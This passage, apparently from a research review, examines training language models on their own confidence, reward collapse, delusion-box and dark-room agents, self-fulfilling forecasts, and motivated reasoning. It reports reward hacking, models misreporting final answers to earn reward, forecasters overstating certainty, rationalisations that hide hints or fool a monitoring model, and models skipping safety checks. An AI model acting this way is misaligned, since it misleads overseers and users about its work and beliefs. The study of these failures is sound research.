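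In the runs that stayed stable, self-certainty still helped distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. The 3-billion-parameter model had higher self-certainty on its correct responses, and the two groups were easier to tell apart than after training on true answers. The model may still have been poorly calibrated, because training also raised its certainty overall.

### Better formatting and fewer second thoughts

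Tests often mark a correct answer as wrong if the model doesn't put it in the expected place. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average score on the five tests from 50.2% to 52.8%, about a third of the improvement from the entropy reward.

That comparison may still overstate the benefit of the entropy reward, because the models had trained on the questions in four of the tests. Only GSM8K had separate test questions. On GSM8K, the entropy reward did better than the formatting reward for three of the six models, but by more than one percentage point only for Mistral-7B. Several of the other models had little room to improve because they started above 85%.

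Zhang and colleagues separated formatting from correctness when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to be more certain and tested it on MATH500.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

After 20 updates, a grader that accepted only correctly formatted answers would have counted 28 more correct answers, although the model was solving two fewer problems. The last row differs from the published total because Zhang and colleagues probably swapped two numbers. They report 235 right answers after 40 updates, but their own breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. With either number, the model was solving fewer problems than before training.

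Words such as "but", "wait", "since" and "because" became rarer as models were trained on their own confidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 after 20 updates and 0.003 after 40. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. Zhang and colleagues think that the model first loses needless hesitation, which helps it finish its response within the length limit, and then loses deliberation that it needs, so that it settles on its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

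After writing "wait", a model often rechecks an earlier step, and may confirm or overturn it. A model that stops writing "wait" could therefore be giving up evidence about its own work. As with the overconfident coding agent that learned not to test, training would encourage this if rechecking tended to uncover mistakes the model had been confident about.

A simpler explanation is that these words tend to appear where the next token is hard to predict, so a reward for certainty discourages them whether or not they begin a check. The list also includes "since" and "because", which usually introduce reasons rather than doubts. The timing also fits the earlier explanation poorly, because the largest drop in Qwen2.5-3B came in the first 20 updates, when the number of right answers hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable word counts for a model trained on true answers, which might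 use fewer of these words simply because it had improved.

He and colleagues also object to the idea that high entropy protects reasoning. Models without fine-tuning usually start with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they did worse under a majority-vote reward and collapsed sooner. To show that training had suppressed self-checking, a researcher would have to count the checks themselves and how many caught a mistake.

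### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied longer runs of majority-vote training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on three sets of problems and tested on competitions outside the training data. At first it improved about as fast as it did when trained on true answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled by its peak. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

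A majority vote rewards a model's attempts for agreeing with one another, without checking them against the question. If 80% of a model's attempts at each question agree, it earns an average of 0.8 per attempt, even if the majority answer is always correct. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer is therefore optimal for this reward, and that training is likely to find this policy if it is easier to learn than mathematics.

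How confident the collapsed model was depends on how belief is measured. It was certain by majority vote, because its final answers agreed almost perfectly, but extremely uncertain by a token-based measure, because the text before those answers had very high entropy.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that still reasoned sensibly after its training had collapsed. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions and rewarded when its final answer matched the most common one among its own attempts. After 846 updates, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward because all the other attempts at those questions also ended in 0.

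This is closer to misreporting than to self-deception, because training changed what the model reported but left at least some of its working intact. It is not much like motivated reasoning in people. Kunda's subjects could reach the conclusion they wanted only if they could justify it. This model gave no justification for 0, and it didn't need one because the reward depended only on the final answer.

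Other researchers have found the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp fall under majority voting in three Qwen models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small mathematics model got better at some AMC problems and worse at others, probably because training kept rewarding wrong majority answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this effect confirmation bias in *Beyond Majority Voting*, and try to reduce it by giving more weight to attempts in which the model is confident of its steps.

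### When and how training collapses

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems. When the reward was based on a majority vote, the model at first matched or outperformed the same model trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting the researchers tried for batch size, KL penalty, number of attempts and sampling randomness. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

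The rewards failed in different ways. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, as the formula would suggest. Rewards that averaged certainty over tokens, by entropy or log-probability, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an entropy reward. The model was already prone to repeating itself, and after a few updates it produced the same character whatever the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues may have avoided this because they started with instruction-tuned models.

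The number of training problems mattered more than most settings. In runs of 600 updates each, training was stable on up to 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starts and found the same difference. Too much practice on each problem cannot be the cause of the collapse, because the model trained on each of the 32 problems 600 times and on each of the 512 problems fewer than 40 times.

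He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few problems without changing its general behaviour, while a large set forces broader changes. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. That difference is small compared with the difference in outcome. The evidence is also consistent with Ding's account, in which a preference shared by many questions has time to grow.

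A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, all the majority answers in training were still wrong. The model nevertheless improved on AIME and AMC and did not collapse. It could not have improved by learning the right answers to its training problems, because the reward favoured wrong ones. It may have learned better formatting, or become more decisive on other questions where the answer it initially favoured was right.

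The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for average log-probability. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the original preference. Training on any of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong responses still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But those were the same two it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

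### Certainty rises while accuracy falls to zero

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated Intuitor training with three small models. In Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40, and accuracy again fell to zero. Intuitor's accuracy fell less in some runs, including another comparison in the same paper where it dropped from 69.7% to 62.7%.

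In one example relevant to the missing "waits", Qwen3-1.7B had to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than 284 itself), then do the same for the result. Before its decline, the model correctly listed 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. By the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off the list. It then wrote "Wait" and checked the numbers already on the list, without noticing that one was missing. This response had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier, correct one. The example shows that a model can keep using the language of self-correction when its checks no longer correct anything, but Lu and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so it can't show how common such checks are.

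Lu and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show why accuracy can rise before it falls. Suppose a language model's response initially has an 80% chance of starting in a muddled way, a 19% chance of starting with a correct method and a 1% chance of starting with a wrong shortcut. The language model is least certain about the rest of the response after a muddled start (score 0), more certain after the correct method (score 1) and most certain after the shortcut (score 2). Training multiplies each initial probability by exp(θ × score), as in Caplin and Leahy's formula, and rescales the results to sum to 1, with θ growing as training continues. The probability of the correct method rises to about 52% at θ = 2.2, but falls to about 25% at θ = 4, when the shortcut's probability reaches about 73%.

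Rewarding self-certainty can favour an answer that began with a 1% probability if it makes the rest of the response easy to predict, whereas a majority vote usually strengthens the initial favourite. The self-certainty reward then favours a particular kind of conclusion, which makes the comparison with motivated reasoning stronger.

### A more selective use of the same signal

Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging was part of the problem, since a long stretch of near-certain text can hide low certainty elsewhere in a response. Their method, SIF, sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over this ranking. One response beats another if its average certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same question, and 0 otherwise.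 Training excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens, then any question whose remaining responses all have the same reward.

The researchers trained each model on MATH for 115 updates and averaged its accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. They used the final version of the model for SIF and the best version saved during training for the other methods.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
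|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 39.2% | 24.7% |
| Average self-certainty (Intuitor) | 34.5% | 43.5% | 24.9% |
| Majority vote | 35.6% | 43.7% | 27.1% |
| SIF | 39.2% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| True answers | 36.1% | 43.8% | 27.6% |

SIF did better than training on true answers on both Qwen models and worse on Llama. The Qwen results are striking for a reward that never uses an answer key, but they come from short training runs in which the methods shared the same settings. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on true answers keeps improving a model after majority voting has peaked, so true answers might overtake SIF in a longer run. SIF also has an advantage early in training. When all eight attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, a reward for correctness gives them the same score and so provides no training signal, while SIF can still score some higher than others.

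The windows seem to matter. When Lu and colleagues simply rewarded the two responses with the highest average certainty out of eight, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH after 20 updates but finished at 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses from Intuitor's training did not prevent a collapse either, as accuracy fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. In a separate 40-update test, however, a rule almost identical to rewarding the top two finished only half a percentage point behind SIF, so the windows may help mainly in longer training. The researchers ran each MATH variant only once and did not test the windows separately from the minimum length in the longer runs.

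SIF slowed the decline but may not have stopped it. Its accuracy on training problems fell from 75.2% in the middle of the run to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. Both declines happened within one pass through the data. The most stable settings in He and colleagues' experiments lasted about four passes before they failed, so only a longer test could show that SIF avoids collapse.

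### How much the models already knew

Much of the improvement probably came from abilities that the models already had but did not reliably use. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 33.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before training, and between about 76% and 80% after training with any of the rewards they tried, including one based on the correct answers. The model is unlikely to have learned the same arithmetic from such different rewards in 115 updates. GSM8K alone accounts for almost four of the 15 points by which SIF raised the model's average.

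Training a model on its own confidence did not help when the model had little existing ability to draw out. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the near-zero score of Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which had not learned to respond to their prompts. Models outside the Qwen family that did improve often gained less than Qwen models. On competition problems, Intuitor raised the score of the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model from 43.6% to 47.6%, and that of OLMo-2-7B from 30.2% to 37.2%. The OLMo result is useful because the model's developers published its training data, so others can check whether the data included the test questions.

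A model can also have too little uncertainty left to benefit. Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of an untuned model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below hardly improved. This fits the idea that the reward removes indecision and then brings little further benefit. Prabhudesai and colleagues did improve instruction-tuned models, but mostly on questions the models had trained on.

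He and colleagues found that the time until collapse also depends on the starting model, and not simply on its size. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within about 40 updates and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training on true answers. He and colleagues attribute this to how well a model's initial confidence matches its accuracy.

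Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained two with 14 billion, which improved without collapsing. Zuo and colleagues trained one with 32 billion, which ended at 24.0% on AIME, hardly better than the 23.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series. Their training sets were also small, with at most about 500 questions and only 30 for AIME, and He and colleagues would expect training on so few questions to be stable. No one in these studies tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model would collapse when trained on thousands of questions.

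## Choosing inputs and questions that are easy to be certain about

Zhao and colleagues trained a model that raised its average certainty by adding a solved problem to its response, although it was no surer of the original answer. An agent can also raise its certainty by choosing easier tasks. Suppose a coding agent can write a difficult program that will work 60% of the time or a trivial one that will work 99% of the time, and it knows both figures. If its reward equals its confidence, it gets 0.6 for the difficult program and 0.99 for the trivial one, so training favours the trivial one even though the agent has weighed the evidence correctly in both cases.

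The martingale property limits how a consistent reasoner can expect its confidence in one claim to change, but it does not rule out swapping that claim for another. The agent can also keep the original claim and control what it observes, or influence events so that its prediction comes true.

### A box that rewrites observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the world, and the agent sees only the result. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

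Ring and Orseau's agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the best expected result. No computer could run it, but its failures can't come from a lack of intelligence. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, and that nothing can harm the agent while it uses the box.

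A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is 0.5. It can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so it can still get information about the world.

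A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations match a goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. The box can produce the matching observations directly. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world and three with the box, it will try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. This result depends on defining the goal by what the agent observes.

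A prediction-seeking agent is rewarded whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can program the box to show an endless row of zeros and never make another mistake. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal predictor makes fewer errors in discovering the box than in learning how the whole world works, so it will come to rely on the box first. Of the four agents, this one's reward is most like a reward for certainty. Its confidence in seeing zeros is accurate, but it no longer observes the world.

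A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date, so it looks for observations that it can't predict. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world, and they expect similar behavior from an agent that is still learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the conclusion may fail if the box can generate random observations, because the agent could then feed itself noise that it would never learn to predict.

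Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than full proofs. The arguments are about which behavior would maximize each reward, but a real training process might never find the box.

They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In that world, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one that only tries to survive, because it can show itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to look at the world to notice threats, but looking exposes it to observations it may fail to predict.

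### Rewarding the state of the world that the agent infers

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed removing the incentive to use the box by changing what the agent's utility depends on. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world that the model infers. Hibbard illustrates this with the example of caring about the happiness of Hibbard's own dogs. They are out of sight, but Hibbard is confident that they are in the kitchen, infers from their silence that they are resting, and judges that they are reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would be no substitute, because it would not change that judgement.

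In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can observe a switch that takes a new random position every four steps and otherwise stays where it is. The agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of three guesses in four and gets the fourth right half the time, so it averages 0.875 points per guess. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent's model includes the effect of overwriting, so it predicts the lower score and keeps watching.

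In the other, similar example, Hibbard proves that the agent will not delude itself, but argues only informally that it would learn the right model. Another proof shows that an agent of this general type would not rewrite its own utility function, assuming, among other things, that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not establish the result for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model. In a world without randomness, an agent that has learned the rules gains nothing by continuing to look.

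A further problem arises if the reward can bias the inference itself. In both examples, the agent's expected utility is its own probability that its guess is right, which makes it a belief-based reward. This is safe for Hibbard's agent because it chooses its model by a fixed rule that the utility does not influence. The rule favours simple models that explain the agent's past observations well. If the utility did influence the rule, the agent might come to believe that the switch never moves. It would then calculate a utility of 1 without looking, while guessing correctly only half the time. A language model that infers the state of the world in its chain of thought lacks this protection, because the chain of thought is part of what training reinforces.

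*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This answer is reasonable for accidental errors, which tend to harm the agent, but less convincing for an error that raises the agent's reward, like the belief that the switch never moves.

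The agent may also have to infer its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human who judges the state of the world and an agent that sees only a reward signal, which it can alter. If a chess program fixes its sensor at "win", the signal no longer depends on what the judge thinks. A program that used the signal to learn its goal would have corrupted its evidence about that goal as well as its reward.

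### The dark room

Neuroscience has a puzzle similar to that of the prediction-seeking agent. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the animal's model assigns to it. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 6.6 bits. The principle seems to imply that an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

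Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the puzzle as a conversation. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Suppose an animal expects darkness 1% of the time and, the rest of the time, one of 32 about equally likely daylight scenes. Each daylight scene has a surprise of about 5 bits and darkness has 6.6, so the dark room is more surprising. Animals that evolved to live in caves expect darkness, and they do stay in the dark.

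The reply works only if the animal keeps its expectations while it is in the room. If they came only from recent experience, the animal would come to expect darkness, and its surprise would fall towards zero. Friston attributes the lasting expectations to evolution and development.

Christopher Thornton objects that a theory with such freedom in choosing expectations can fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears on camera, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Andy Clark, the philosopher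 in the conversation, doubts that this can account for every important feature of a mind. The dispute is conceptual, and no experiment in the paper settles it. But Thornton's example shows why a developer who rewards low surprise can't predict the resulting behaviour without knowing how the agent assigns probabilities.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to minimise surprise in games and simulated robots. The basic method fits a probability distribution to the states visited so far in the episode, then rewards the agent with the logarithm of the current state's probability. If an agent has spent nine of its ten steps in one square and one in another, it gets about −0.11 for being in the first square and −2.30 for being in the second. The distribution resets each episode, so the agent lacks the lasting expectations that Friston's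 reply depends on.

The agents nevertheless learned useful skills. Without any reward for the score, they played Tetris almost perfectly, dodged fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and kept a simulated human figure from sliding off a cliff. These worlds become less predictable when the agent does nothing. In Tetris, the pieces pile up in changing patterns unless the player clears them. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse because they built varied piles of blocks and made the figure jump off the cliff.

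Avoiding surprise can even lead an agent to search. In another game, enemies chased the agent, and it could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes. The agent did not get there when it was trained only to minimise surprise. When it also received a bonus for exploring, it learned to look for the doors, which meant more surprise at first but much less later.

Agents rewarded for minimising surprise can still fall into the dark room problem, where they do nothing, if their world stays still. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in two small grid worlds, one with randomly moving butterflies to catch and one with a maze to escape. The surprise-minimising agent caught butterflies, which left fewer things moving, but stood still in the maze. An agent that maximised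 surprise escaped the maze but avoided the butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, trained surprise-minimising agents 15 times in similar worlds. Even at its best point in training, the average agent escaped the maze only 1% of the time.

An agent that stands still in the maze is much like the models Shafayat and colleagues trained with majority voting, which learned to give the same answer to every question. Both rewards measure agreement among an agent's own states or answers, so both are high when those are all the same. In Tetris, an agent has no comparable way to keep its states the same without playing well.

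### Rewards for learning and the attraction of noise

A developer could instead reward an agent for encountering things it failed to predict. This gets the agent out of the dark room but may leave it watching television static, which it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

A reward for information gain avoids the problem in theory by counting only the surprise that learning could remove. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it as

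information gain = *H*(next observation) − E[*H*(next observation, given the rules of the world)],

where *H* is entropy and E is an average over the rules that the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin or a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, both have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the rules would remove all the uncertainty about the trick coin and none about the fair one, so the information gain is 1 bit for the trick coin and 0 for the fair coin. A reward for prediction error is the same for both coins at first. After one toss, the trick coin holds no more surprises, and the agent goes on tossing the fair coin forever.

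The formula is an exact identity, but a large network can't calculate its second term exactly. One approximation trains several predictors and rewards the agent where they disagree. On pure noise, the predictors should settle on the same average guess, so the reward should fade. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's butterfly world, however, agents with this reward caught 1.72 butterflies per episode, fewer than the 2.29 caught by agents moving at random. Agents with a simpler reward based on prediction error did well in both worlds, even though that reward is vulnerable to noise in theory. They caught 3.26 butterflies per episode, and their success rate in the maze reached 100%. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that the noise was about equally strong everywhere, in which case it would not attract the agent to any particular place.

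Their own method rewards an estimate of information gain and penalises unpredictable outcomes. It averaged 3.47 butterflies per episode. Its success rate in the maze peaked at 79% but fell to 4% by the end of training. Once the agent had learned the maze, it gained nothing by reaching the exit again.

Trivial facts can also provide as much information gain as important ones. Unlike television static, a file of random digits stays the same when the agent reads it again, so each new digit provides about 3.3 bits of real information. A coding agent rewarded for information gain could keep reading such files instead of testing its program.

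### Predictions that influence their own truth

An agent can also become more certain by influencing the event it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that change the probability of the predicted event. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

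Proper scoring rules give the best expected score to an honest forecast, normally on the assumption that the forecaster has no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The squared error is a proper scoring rule in which lower scores are better. It equals (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't.

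Suppose that an event has probability *P* = 0.3 + 0.5*q* when the forecaster says *q*. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The expected squared error is

*P*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *P*)*q*² = 0.3 − 0.1*q*,

so it keeps falling as *q* rises. The same error can be split into *P*(1 − *P*), which measures how uncertain the event is, and (*q* − *P*)², which measures how inaccurate the forecast is.

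| Forecast *q* | True probability *P* | Uncertainty of the event | Inaccuracy of the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The best forecast is 1, although the event then fails to happen one time in five. The forecaster loses 0.04 through inaccuracy but gains 0.08 because its forecast makes the event more predictable. As with the optimistic investor in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the first small step away from accuracy does almost no harm and brings a real gain. If the event's probability were 0.2 + 0.5*q* instead, the accurate forecast would be 0.4 and the best one would be 0. The forecaster has no preference about whether the event happens and pushes it towards whichever certainty is nearer.

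This forecaster need not deceive itself, since it may correctly estimate the true probability at 80% and still report 100% because that scores better. The misstatement is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If the probability is 0.48 + 0.2*q*, the accurate forecast is again 0.6, but the highest-scoring forecast is about 0.633, which makes the true probability about 0.607.

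Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest forecast gets the best score when forecasts don't influence the outcome), there is a case where exactly one forecast is accurate but a different one scores better. If the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is both accurate and less than completely certain. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the influence, a special scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the developer likes, but it must penalize an error at some probabilities vastly more than the same error at others. They also prove that with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

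Accuracy does not remove every bad incentive either. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster restricted to these three would avoid 60% and have no preference between the bank probably surviving and probably failing. An agent that forecasts its own success has even more control, since it can deliberately answer wrongly and predict that it will fail.

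The training method can affect whether a forecaster learns to exploit its influence on outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that treat the outcomes of the last forecast as fixed while adjusting the next one. In the worked case, the event happens 75% of the time after a forecast of 0.9, so the forecast moves to 0.75, then to 0.675, and eventually to 0.6. The researchers prove that several such methods lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning that compares the scores of different forecasts after they have had their effect would instead push the forecast towards 1. They calculated the best forecasts in simulated cases but did not train a forecasting system, so their work does not show how readily a language model would learn to exploit its influence.

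## Signs of motivated reasoning in language models trained on other rewards

Researchers have also found what looks like motivated reasoning in models that, as far as outsiders know, no developer rewarded for being confident. Most of these studies tested finished models, so they show how the models behave but not, on their own, why. A model may give a slanted argument because it was earlier rewarded for the conclusion, but it may also be copying how people argue in its training text, saving effort, or overlooking something it has read.

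These explanations predict different behavior. If a reward causes the slant, reversing the reward should reverse the slant. If the model is saving effort, it should look at evidence when doing so takes no effort. If it has overlooked some evidence, it should use that evidence once somebody points it out.

### Excuses that follow the reward

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) chose rewards to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to behave in one way, then instructed each copy to do the opposite. In the first of five settings, they rewarded the copy for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank, then instructed it to avoid harm.

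The other four settings used two sets of questions. One set offered a choice between a certain but middling outcome and a gamble, and the other between a reward now and a larger one later. For each set, one copy of the model learned to recommend the first option and then received instructions to favour the second, while another copy learned to recommend the second and was then told to favour the first. In these four settings, the training reward depended only on which option the model recommended and whether it used the right format, so nothing directly encouraged bad arguments.

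The later instructions were a "constitution", a list of principles that the models had to apply to their answers. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed it less and less, and their justifications became more strained. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Another was given a principle about long-term benefit but recommended an immediate reward, reasoning that the person might not need the money in a year.

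A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its average rating rose during training in all five settings. To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 responses on the same scale. The researcher's and the model's scores were identical for 27 responses and within one point for 46, but at opposite ends of the scale for one. All 50 responses came from a single round of one setting, so the check is weaker evidence about the ratings in the other four. Howe and Carroll also found that strained reasoning could lead a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected.

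The copy rewarded for choosing guaranteed outcomes made excuses for caution, while the copy rewarded for choosing gambles made excuses for risk. The copies started out identical and differed in what training had rewarded, so the reward must have determined which conclusion they defended. Imitation of human text can explain how the model learned to write excuses, but not this difference between the copies.

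It is less clear that the excuses helped the models reach their answers. Training may have already fixed the choice, and the model then wrote something under each principle. In the four choice settings, the prompt also asked the model to say what it thought the correct response was before it went through the principles, which encourages the model to defend that response. The models obeyed the constitution more often when Howe and Carroll simply told them to follow it, but in most settings obedience still declined over training. The experiment used one family of models, did each training run once and tested each copy on about 60 questions.

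### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

A model can also defend an answer it took from elsewhere. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer the model had supposedly given, or a tag in the prompt that marked one choice as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and studied cases where its chain of thought did not mention the hint.

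They then trained a probe, a small program that predicts something about a model from the numbers inside its network (its activations). Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could partly predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. It scored between 65% and 82%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. This early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought, at telling switches from cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

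In one model, a probe could also identify which choice the hint pointed to, with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer, even though it never mentions the hint in writing.

These results fit a model that settles on an answer early and then argues for it, but they don't show that the model had anything to gain. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a reasoner who is unsure should sometimes adopt it. The models switched most often on common-sense questions and least often on algebra, where they could work out the answer themselves. The probe might therefore be detecting uncertainty rather than a plan to rationalise. Leaving out the hint makes the explanation misleading, but people also tend to explain an answer by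 arguing for it rather than saying who suggested it, so imitation is a plausible cause of the omission.

### Will a model look at a safety report?

Skipping evidence is harder to detect than explaining it away, because the model may write nothing about the evidence it skipped. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces a test called SAFE, in which a model decides whether to launch an AI system, such as an assistant for emergency medicine or a fraud detector. The model can first inspect a safety report. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing. The test varies the chance that the report contains a problem, how serious the problem would be, and how many points the model loses by inspecting the report.

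OpenAI's o3 inspected the report in 48% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 68%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 96%. All except Opus inspected much less often as the cost rose. The seriousness of the possible problem mattered even more. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be severe.

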